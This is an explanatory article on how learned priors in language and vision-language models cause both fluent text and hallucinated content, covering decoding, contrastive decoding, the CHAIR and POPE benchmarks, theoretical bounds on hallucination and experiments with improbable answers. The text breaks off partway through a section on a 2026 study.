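# Useful and harmful learned priors in language model generation

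## What a learned prior is and how it enters a model's choice of words

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to make these estimates from very large amounts of writing, in which some sequences appear constantly and others hardly ever. A learned prior is the probability a model gives to a word or phrase because of those patterns, before the particular input has any effect. Researchers who work on images usually call it a language prior. Learned priors make a model's output fluent, but they also make models state what is usual when the input shows something else.

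A model that describes photographs may write that there is a computer on the desk when the picture shows an office with no computer. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces this problem with an office scene in which the "computer" is absent, and attributes it to word associations the model learned from its training on text. The same training also supplied the sentence's verb, its word order and the article before "computer". Whether we can remove the false detail without damaging the grammar depends on how a prior enters the model's choice of words.

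### From scores to words

Models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that every result is positive and the results add up to one:

p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

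The model adds one token to the end of the text, then repeats the computation with the longer text as input. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, expresses the probability of a whole passage as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. A bad choice therefore affects the choices after it. Once the model has written "computer", the next words have to continue a text that contains that word.

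Suppose a model is describing a desk that holds a lamp. It has written "On the desk there is a", and only three next words are possible, with logits of 5.0 for "computer", 4.5 for "lamp" and 3.0 for "plant". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 57%, 35% and 8%.

A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "computer" every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "computer" in about 57 descriptions out of 100. Common variants trim or reshape the distribution before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a total of p, and a temperature setting makes the distribution sharper or flatter. Greedy decoding and plain sampling both have known faults. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022)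 gives an example in which greedy decoding keeps repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", while sampling can produce a nonsensical "Washington". The correct continuation, "1961", had a probability of only 0.1.

The decoding rule also matters for the office picture. If the first two scores were swapped so that "lamp" led, greedy decoding would never mention a computer, while sampling would still mention one about a third of the time. The error rate therefore depends on the decoding rule even when the prior stays the same.

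### How the photograph enters the scores

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe three parts: the encoder, the language model, and a network that aligns the two. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text, separately. They then align the two on pairs of images and captions, and finally tune the result on instructions about images. The logits now depend on three things at once:

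p(next token) = softmax[ logit(next token | image, prompt, preceding text) ]

This formula does not check a finished sentence against the picture. The logit of 5.0 for "computer" is a single number that doesn't show how much came from the pixels and how much from the habit of writing about offices, which is why the two are hard to tell apart.

A learned prior can have more than one source. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes language priors, which come with the language model, from statistical bias in the image collections used for later training. Many of those collections derive from MSCOCO, a large set of everyday photographs with captions and object labels. A few objects are very common in it, and some, such as laptop, mouse and keyboard, often appear together. A model may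 thus have learned to expect a computer in an office from both text and captions, with both influences combined in the same logit.

### Useful and harmful describe an effect

A learned prior is useful when it keeps text grammatical and coherent, or when it supplies a correct expectation. It is harmful when it makes the model state something that its input or the facts do not support. These are better understood as two effects than as two kinds of association, because the same association can have either effect.

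If a second office photograph shows a computer half hidden behind a chair, the expectation that misled the model before now helps it choose the right word. Similarly, Leng and colleagues describe a model that expects bananas to be yellow or green, which is right about most bananas but wrong about the black one in their test picture. They call such priors "generally useful". *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) calls an example prior-consistent when the expected answer matches the answer supported by the image, and prior-conflicting when they differ. A model could answer every prior-consistent example correctly without using the image, so only prior-conflicting examples show whether it relies on the prior or the image.

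Zhao and colleagues draw the line somewhat differently, defining "essential priors" as purely linguistic patterns that are independent of the image and "detrimental priors" as those that introduce content unrelated to it. The word "a" after "there is" would be essential. The expectation of a computer in the second photograph is useful but not essential in their sense, because it concerns what offices contain rather than how English works. A method that keeps only the essential priors and suppresses the rest could therefore suppress useful ones.

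*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang and Veselovsky, 2025) studies tasks with one right answer, such as counting or forming an acronym. A model sometimes fails at these tasks because it has learned an implicit distribution over sequences of tokens and produces a more familiar sequence instead of the right answer.

Measuring a prior is harder than defining one. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) states that "language prior" has no clear definition or quantitative measure in a dataset or task, so researchers use indirect measures. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) treats the answer a model gives without the image as its prior answer, then counts how often the model keeps that answer when shown the image. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained a separate text-only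 model on captions. A captioning model had added a nonexistent fork to its description of a plate of broccoli. The text-only model ranked "fork" first at that point in the sentence, while a model that used only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

Both stand-ins only approximate the model's prior. A question about a missing picture is an unusual input for a vision-language model and may produce unusual answers. A separate text model has its own prior, which may differ from the captioning model's.

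### Contradicting the input and being wrong about the world

Hallucination, in the broad sense, is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the input. Researchers disagree about which of these criteria to apply. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct.

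An answer can meet either standard while failing the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes an input stating that Google was founded in 2001 and a model answering 1998, which is factually right but unfaithful to the input. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the reverse case, in which a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is factually wrong, because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games by the time the paper was written, but it is faithful to everything the model had access to. *HalluLens* reserves the term "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the input or the training data, so it classifies the Tokyo answer separately, as a matter of factuality.

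Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by having the evaluator state what counts as the true state of affairs, which part of it bears on the question, and which source takes precedence if sources conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. For the office description, the standard is the photograph, so mentioning the computer is a hallucination. For the founding of Google, the learned prior for "1998" is harmful if the standard is the document and useful if it is the historical record. Whether a prior is useful or harmful therefore depends on the task as well as the input. Studies of image description nearly always use the photograph as the standard, or in practice a list of the objects in it, so their results do not automatically apply to false statements about the world.

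### Subtracting a second run

If the prior's share of a logit is invisible, one way to estimate it is to run the model twice. Contrastive decoding does this. The first run uses the real input. The second, the contrast run, uses something that ought to leave the prior standing while removing what the real input contributes. The method then amplifies the first set of scores and subtracts the second:

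new logit = (1 + α) × original logit − α × logit from the contrast run

The number α is the contrast strength. At α = 0 the formula gives ordinary decoding, and larger values exaggerate the differences between the runs. The first version, by Li and colleagues in *Contrastive Decoding*, was text-only. They subtracted the log-probabilities of a small language model from those of a large one, on the theory that repetition and drift are worse in small models. Leng and colleagues applied the idea to images, using the same photograph under heavy random noise for the contrast run and setting α to 1. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) lists other designs, including no image, a deceptive instruction, and different crops of the scene. Zhao and colleagues use an unrelated photograph for the contrast run.

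In the desk example, suppose that noise hides the lamp, so the contrast run gives 5.0 to "computer", 3.0 to "lamp" and 3.0 to "plant". With α = 1, the new logits are 5.0, 6.0 and 3.0. "Lamp" now has about 71% of the probability and "computer" about 26%. If the photograph had contained a computer, the original logit for "computer" would have been higher, say 7.0, and the same subtraction would have raised it to 9.0. In this idealised case, the subtraction makes an expected word less likely only when the picture doesn't support it.

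With a real vocabulary, subtraction can favour absurd tokens, because any token whose score is much lower in the contrast run gets a high result. In the "1961" example, the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion. The small model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower, so "NetMessage" got the highest contrast score of all. Subtraction can also give ordinary good text too low a score. Once the first half of "unicorn" is in place, both models give the second half a probability close to 0.99, so the difference is almost zero and bad continuations score higher. Leng and colleagues acknowledge the same danger with images. Output from a distorted picture still follows grammar and common sense, so penalising all of it would penalise useful priors along with harmful ones.

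The plausibility constraint is the usual repair. It excludes every token whose original probability is below a set fraction β (beta) of the top token's:

keep a token only if p(token) ≥ β × p(most probable token)

Both groups set the fraction at 0.1, though Li and colleagues write it as α, which could be mistaken for the contrast strength. In the desk example, the cut-off is a tenth of 57%, or 5.7%, so all three candidates pass and "NetMessage" is excluded. In the "unicorn" example, only the correct ending passes, so the subtraction cannot change the choice.

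But the constraint also pushes sampling towards greedy decoding, because it removes unlikely tokens whether or not any subtraction takes place. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the improvement in free-form descriptions entirely to this effect rather than to the subtraction.

### What CHAIR and POPE count

Two benchmarks supply much of the evidence on images. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which checks the objects in a caption against the objects in the picture. It has two forms:

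CHAIR-I = false object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one false object / all captions

Lower scores are better on both CHAIR-I and CHAIR-S. In one example, a model describes a woman on a phone sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is false, so it scores 0.33 on CHAIR-I and 1 on CHAIR-S. The metrics cover 80 types of object from MSCOCO. A program converts words to the singular and maps synonyms onto this list, so "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as a special case so that it doesn't count as a dog. The list of objects actually in the image comes from both image labels and captions written by people, because each source misses some objects.

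CHAIR evaluates only objects, as *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) points out, so getting a lamp's colour wrong does not affect the score. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses it to evaluate detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, asks a model yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a computer in the image?" instead of having it write a caption. Li and colleagues designed it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, after finding that a small change in the instruction could double a model's CHAIR scores. Half the questions concern objects that are in the image, and the other half concern absent ones. The absent objects can be anything in the random setting, the most frequent objects in the dataset in the popular setting, and the objects that most often appear with the image's contents in the adversarial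 setting. The office photograph belongs in the adversarial setting, since a desk and a chair would prompt a question about the object that usually appears with them.

Results appear as accuracy or F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects the model confirms. The even split between "yes" and "no" questions makes it easy to spot a model that always agrees. One early model, mPLUG-Owl, answered yes to 96% of the questions in the random setting and got 53% of them right. Recent work such as *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats POPE accuracy as a measure of hallucination.

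Neither CHAIR nor POPE measures fluency. A caption reading "desk desk chair" would get a perfect CHAIR score if the picture held a desk and a chair, so a suppression method that removed the computer but damaged the grammar would still look like a success. POPE needs only one word per answer. Fluency has to be tested separately, as Li and colleagues did for *Contrastive Decoding*. They asked crowd workers to compare pairs of continuations and choose the more fluent, meaning grammatical English with a natural flow, and to judge separately which stayed on topic.

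### What the evidence has to settle

Li and colleagues tested four vision-language models on MSCOCO images and found that roughly half of the hallucinated objects in each image were among the ten most common in the dataset. This suggests that learned priors cause the errors but doesn't establish it, because common objects are also the ones that captions most often mention correctly. Experiments that change the input, or change which answer is usual, can provide stronger evidence.

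Any test that separates harmful priors from useful ones would have to judge each word separately for each picture, because "computer" can be wrong for one picture of an office and correct for another. The test would also have to work without the right answer, since the model would be unnecessary if the answer were already known.

A lower CHAIR score is, at most, evidence that the model makes fewer errors. To establish that suppressing a prior removes errors without reducing fluency, researchers must also measure fluency and show that the score fell because the prior was weakened, not because the decoding rule changed.

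## Theory: why the same training yields fluent text and false statements

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to give high probability to text people have written. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that gives "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna" is a good predictor, and a phone keyboard could use it to suggest words. If the same model writes such sentences unprompted, nearly all will be false, because it has learned how people write about lunch but has no information about who ate what.

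Kalai and Vempala were the first to turn this observation into a lower bound on the rate of false statements.

### Writing valid text and recognising it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalised the bound by comparing writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. It showed that a model that would do badly at judging validity must also make errors when writing.

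They divide all plausible strings of text into a valid set V and a set of errors E. The classification test draws half its examples from the training text, which they assume to be entirely valid, and half evenly from E. Any language model can take this test if we count a string as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is then:

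error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and the total the training text gives them.

The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts some errors, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it must generate them at least as often as they occur in the error half of the test. If the classifier rejects some share of the valid text, that share of the training text's probability lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model must have about as much there too. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must be errors. Adding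 the two cases gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because the test is half errors and half valid text.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and the model has to name a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half the test, so the classifier's error rate is 1/2, and δ is zero because no date is above the threshold. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

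A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would be badly calibrated, since people who write about birthdays usually give a date. Pretraining tends to reduce this miscalibration, δ, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down will bring the model closer to its training text.

Kalai and colleagues regard errors as inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. A system that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise declined to answer would never hallucinate. Later training could move models toward declining when they don't know the answer, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better on them than one that admits uncertainty.

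### Facts that appear only once

To predict an error rate, we need to know how many facts the model has never encountered. We can't count them directly from the training text, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. That probability is roughly the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays don't appear in it.

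Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern in the other data could reveal. With N training examples, of which a share s concern facts that appear once, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the two middle terms come to about 0.5% and 1.5%. A calibrated model must then be wrong at least 18% of the time. The paper also proves that a calibrated learner can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

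The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how many others are missing. The model may have memorised those that appear once, so they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong. For the missing birthdays, the model has a strong learned prior about the form of the answer but almost none about its content. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

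The argument doesn't cover every false statement. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to publications, since most references appear many times in the training text, or to make arithmetic mistakes, since arithmetic follows rules. These errors need another explanation, such as limited capacity.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent false statements. In their setting, any model that produces statements absent from its training data will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. For example, if there are a million unseen statements and at most a thousand are true, then with 99% probability, at least 90% of what the model produces beyond its training data will be false.

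This result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption rules out useful priors about facts, because a useful prior is a reason to think one unseen statement is more likely than another. Training text about many offices, for example, is evidence that the next office is more likely to contain a desk than a giraffe. Das and Srivastava relaxed the assumption in an experiment with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the error rate still closely followed the rate of new statements. However, they asked judges only whether each text could be a review, so the experiment measured malformed text more than false claims.

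### Avoiding errors and covering the whole language

A model that writes only "I am a language model" makes no errors but is useless. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked in *On the Limits of Language Generation* whether a model that learns from correct examples alone can eventually stop making errors while remaining able to produce every correct statement, an ability they call breadth.

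A toy case with numbers in place of sentences shows the difficulty. A learner sees random examples from a "language" known to be either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one. If 57 hasn't come up so far, it may be the excluded number or just rare. A learner that produces only numbers larger than any it has seen will eventually pass the excluded number and make no more errors, but it will never fill the gaps between the numbers it has seen. A learner that fills every gap will produce 57 even when 57 is the excluded number.

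Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises whenever the examples never let a learner work out which language it is seeing. This is true of most interesting collections of possible languages, and the proof covers any system that writes one token at a time. Negative examples remove the conflict. A learner told that 57 is wrong can exclude it and fill the other gaps, and with enough such corrections it can achieve both aims for any collection of languages that could be written out as a list. The researchers take this as a theoretical argument for human feedback after pretraining.

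In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the model keep making errors forever, but only at a limited rate. Even a rate of zero allows infinitely many errors if they become rare enough, as when a model errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The researchers found that allowing errors at a rate of zero makes it possible to generate some collections of languages that can't be generated if errors must eventually stop, and that every increase in the permitted rate adds more collections.

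Accepting more errors does not always let a model gain breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues construct collections of languages from which a model can learn to generate without any further errors, but it covers only a negligible share of the language, and allowing a higher error rate, however high, does not increase that share. They leave open whether a higher error rate can increase breadth in other cases.

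These differences appear only in collections too large to write out even as an infinite list. For any collection that can be listed, earlier work had already found a method that eventually stops making errors and still covers half the language. Half is the maximum in this setting because the examples may use up the rest. The trade-off of Kalavasis and colleagues is about complete coverage, so it is no reason to expect that removing a few errors from a model's output must make the output much narrower. Breadth is also different from fluency, since a model could write perfect English about very few things.

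### When the answer is in the input

Inventing a computer in the office photograph is a different kind of error from inventing a birthday, because the photograph shows whether a computer is there. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors about a source it is given, since a system that can check its output against the source can filter them out.

The more general bound of Kalai and colleagues allows for an input and covers models that cannot use it. Their example is a model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Because it uses only the words "out of" in both cases, it must be wrong at least half the time.

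Current vision-language models are not cut off from the image in this way. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared the internal states of ten models on pictures such as a blue banana, and found that the models encoded the visual information about as strongly when they gave the usual answer as when they answered correctly. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) found lower accuracy where the linguistic prior was very strong, even when the models had correctly answered separate questions about the visual evidence. A count of facts missing from the training text can't predict such errors. Explaining them requires an account of how a model combines what it expects with what it is shown.

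### How a prior overrides evidence

Bayes' rule gives the standard for combining the two. It is simplest in terms of odds. For a picture of a banana that is either yellow or green:

odds after the image = prior odds × (probability of this image if yellow / probability of this image if green)

Suppose a model's prior odds are 99 to 1 that a banana is yellow. The banana in the picture is green, and the image is 20 times as probable if the banana is green as if it is yellow. The resulting odds are 99/20, or about 5 to 1 for yellow. Greedy decoding will output "yellow", which is wrong, and sampling will output "green" only about one time in six. With two candidates, the one favored by the prior remains more probable whenever its prior odds are greater than the likelihood ratio against it.

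The answer is wrong for this banana, but the calculation may be sound. If both figures are accurate, about five out of six bananas with these scores are yellow.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether real models combine evidence in this way. They gave four models 2,765 questions, each with a passage of text that supported one answer and an image that supported another. They then blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to make either source less reliable. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, which gives their formula:

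log-odds of the answer = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

An ideal observer would have both weights equal to one. The researchers measured the prior by asking the question alone, and the evidence by supplying one source at a time. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted the models' preferences in cases where both were. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. With both weights fixed at one, it explained 48% to 72%. A rule of following whichever source was more decisive did even worse.

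So the models do seem to add up evidence, but with the wrong weights. In the banana example, if a model gives image evidence a weight of one half, 20 to 1 counts as only about 4.5 to 1, and the final odds for yellow rise to 22 to 1. The same wrong answer can therefore come from a strong prior, weak evidence or a low weight on good evidence. Only the first involves the prior, and a strong prior is not necessarily a fault.

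### What contrastive decoding does to the odds

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, applied contrastive decoding to documents, with a contrast run that leaves the document out. They showed that the subtraction formula can be rewritten in terms of probabilities:

new score = log p(word | input) + α × [log p(word | input) − log p(word)]

All of these probabilities also depend on the prompt and the preceding text. Subtracting log-probabilities gives the same result as subtracting logits, because the two differ only by an amount that is the same for every word, and softmax cancels it.

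The expression in brackets is the pointwise mutual information of the word and the input. It is positive if the input makes the word more probable and negative if less probable. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) had already used this quantity to choose words for summaries, but only at steps where the model was uncertain. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) applied it to images.

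By Bayes' rule, the difference in mutual information between "yellow" and "green" is the logarithm of the evidence ratio. Contrastive decoding therefore changes the odds as follows:

new odds = prior odds × (evidence ratio)^(1 + α)

At α = 1, the odds for the green banana become 99 to 400 (20 × 20), or about 4 to 1 in favor of green, which corrects the error.

In this formula, the prior still counts once, as before, but the evidence now counts twice. People usually describe the method as subtracting the prior, and the formula would explain how grammar could survive that subtraction. When the image has no bearing on a choice between two words, the evidence ratio is 1, and raising it to any power leaves the odds unchanged. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that if a document is irrelevant to the next word, the method has no effect at any value of α.

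This reasoning assumes that the contrast run gives the true prior. *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines that prior for images as the average of the model's predictions over every image that might accompany the text. A single noisy or missing image is a rough substitute. Suppose some green shows through the noise and doubles the odds of green in the contrast run relative to the prior. The contrast run's odds are then 49.5 to 1 for yellow, and at α = 1 the method gives only 2 to 1 for green, because it subtracts part of the evidence for green along with the prior. An unnatural input could also change the scores of purely grammatical words, which the ideal formula does not change.

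### The same method when the image misleads

Now suppose the banana is yellow, but the image is blurred and favours green by 5 to 1. Ordinary decoding gives odds of 99 to 5, or about 20 to 1, for yellow, which is correct. At α = 2 the evidence counts three times, so the odds for yellow fall to 99 to 125, and suppression causes the model to wrongly answer "green".

| Case | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
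|---|---|---|---|
| Green banana, image favours green 20 to 1 | 5 to 1 yellow (wrong) | 4 to 1 green (right) | 81 to 1 green (right) |
| Yellow banana, blurred image favours green 5 to 1 | 20 to 1 yellow (right) | 4 to 1 yellow (right) | 1.3 to 1 green (wrong) |

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) distinguishes these situations for text. In a correction state, the context is right and the prior is wrong, while in a resistance state, the prior is more reliable than the context. When the context and prior agree, strong contrast can disrupt good output. Most contrastive methods assume the context is trustworthy, although a model cannot verify this during generation.

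The results of Shi and colleagues may include a mild case of this. Their method greatly improved answers when a document contradicted what the model had learned. On ordinary questions, where the document was unaltered, it lowered the accuracy of two FLAN-T5 models, from 81.8% to 80.3% and from 85.5% to 82.5%. They attribute the drop to these models having already trained on that set of questions, which meant they had correct priors that the method could weaken. The other six models improved on the same questions.

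In the table, the moderate value α = 1 gives the right answer in both cases, but only because the blurred image is weakly misleading. If greenish lighting made a yellow banana look green by 20 to 1, its scores would be identical to those of the real green banana. Any value of α would then give the same answer for both, and one would be wrong. So we can't tell from the scores alone whether the prior is harmful in a particular sentence.

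Suppression could still reduce errors on average, depending on how accurate the model's odds are. If they are accurate, five out of six bananas with these scores are yellow, and setting α to 1 raises the error rate from one in six to five in six. The method can help overall only if the model's prior is stronger than the facts justify, or if the model gives too little weight to the image. Neither condition follows from the mathematics, and a test set of unusual pictures can't establish either one, because the prior is wrong far more often on such pictures than in ordinary use.

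## Experiments that make the correct answer unexpected

An experimenter who already knows the right answer can test whether a model's prior is misleading it in a particular sentence, which the model's scores don't show. The usual method is to keep the task the same and change only how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text. For example, reversing a list of ten words takes the same steps whether the result is an ordinary sentence or a jumble. If a model succeeds more often when the result is an ordinary sentence, its expectations about text are affecting a task where they should play no part.

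Because the experimenter chooses the answers, the difference in accuracy is caused by how expected those answers are, as long as the two sets of problems are equally hard in other respects. Some studies meet that condition much better than others.

### Ciphers and counting

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of tasks with exactly one right answer. One was to decode sentences in rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The researchers used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate the probability of each decoded sentence, and checked that the encoded versions were about equally improbable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences correctly but only 13% of the low-probability ones. Its accuracy on other tasks followed the same pattern:

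| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |

The article-swapping figures are the hardest to interpret, because a jumbled answer requires a jumbled question, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of the two. Rot-13 allows a cleaner check because encoding and decoding are the same operation, since shifting a letter 13 places twice returns it to where it started. Yet GPT-4 encoded only 21% of the high-probability sentences correctly. The encoded text is improbable, so the difficulty seems to lie more in writing improbable text than in reading it.

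McCoy and colleagues also changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences, so that the correct answer was grammatical but odd. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. They note that this tendency is desirable when it corrects a typing error.

Counting experiments need a further control for list length, because longer lists are harder to count and larger numbers are also rarer in text. The researchers picked numbers that are at least twice as common in web text as numbers close to them, then compared the models' accuracy on each with that on the two numbers below it and the two above. This kept the average list length the same. The models were still much more accurate when the answer was a common number.

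The effect of a prior also depends on how well the model can do the task. On rot-10, a much rarer cipher, GPT-4's answers often had little to do with the encoded text. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. In terms of Bayes' rule, a model that can barely read the cipher has an evidence ratio close to 1, so the prior determines the answer. A better decoder with the same prior would make fewer such errors, so a falling error rate does not by itself show that the prior is weaker.

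The probability of the answer also affected OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tasks with it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but its gap of 45 percentage points between the two kinds of sentence was no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

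Rare tasks also took more tokens. GPT-4 had scored only 3% at forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1-preview scored 99.9% with second letters and 100% with first letters, but used far more tokens for the second letters. A model may therefore still need extra tokens to overcome an expectation that no longer causes errors. o1-preview dates from September 2024, so its scores don't show how accurate current systems are.

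### Looking for the prior inside a model

Zhang and Veselovsky studied the same kind of error in Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose internal workings can be inspected. In one example, the model had to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place. It correctly listed the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then answered with the more common word "infield" instead of "infidel".

Researchers chose three tasks on which models give common answers too often: counting repeated letters, decoding a shift cipher and forming acronyms. In the counting task, the model did well when the answer was a round number, but it got most other counts wrong every time and never gave most numbers as an answer. The researchers then tried two remedies, adding the words "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the question and fine-tuning (a short period of further training) either the whole model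 or one of its 32 layers.

| Task | Original | With the instruction | Whole model tuned | Best single layer tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 72.3% |
| Shift cipher | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

The instruction contains no information about the answer, so the large gains in counting and acronyms suggest that the model was already capable of better answers. The researchers attribute those gains to weaker reliance on the prior. However, they didn't compare the instruction with a neutral one, such as a request to be careful, which might have produced some of the same improvement.

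To find where the prior enters, the researchers used the logit lens. Each layer revises the model's internal representation of the text, and the model normally converts only the last layer's version into logits. The logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer, which gives the scores the model would have produced if it had stopped there. To measure the prior, the researchers asked the model to guess the answer to each cipher question before showing it the coded text. For each question, they checked whether a layer ranked the possible answers in a similar order to the guesses.

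Most layers followed the prior on either all the questions or none. This suggests that the prior can be located in the model, but the correlation doesn't show that those layers cause the errors. The fine-tuning results don't show this either, because the paper's abstract describes tuning the layers that correlate with the prior, whereas the results are for whichever single layer performed best, and the successful ones were among the earlier layers.

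None of the test answers appeared in the 2,000 to 8,000 fine-tuning examples, so a model that correctly counted 43 letters couldn't have memorised that answer during tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy no longer jumped at multiples of ten and instead declined as the lists grew longer, as one would expect if the remaining errors came from the difficulty of counting.

For comparison, the researchers tuned the model on multiplying three-digit numbers and on writing out a letter a given number of times. The correct answers to both are so rare in text that the model is unlikely to have strong expectations about them. Tuning improved performance on these tasks too, but by much less. It therefore seems to have taught some skill in every case and helped more where the prior had been a problem. Another possibility is that training on a wide spread of answers replaced the original prior with one that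 suits the task better, in which 43 is about as likely as 40.

Neither of two simpler interventions improved accuracy on both tasks. Earlier work had found a single direction in a model's internal representation that controls whether the model follows its context or its prior. Adjusting that direction lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 9.5% on counting and from 12.8% to 3.9% on acronyms. Removing a direction associated with common words raised counting accuracy to 19.8% but lowered acronym accuracy to 6.7%. The prior correlates with particular layers, but the researchers found no simple way to weaken it.

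They also didn't test whether the tuned models could still write fluently, answer general questions or do any task other than the one the models were tuned on. The experiment shows that a little training can overcome a prior on a narrow task, but not whether the useful priors survived.

### Wrong answers from models that have the facts

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same conflict in questions about scientists and everyday decisions rather than in rot-13, which few people need a language model to decode. In one example, they describe a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and ask whether he is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The word "not" rules out Einstein, but a model may still choose him because it associates him so strongly with relativity.

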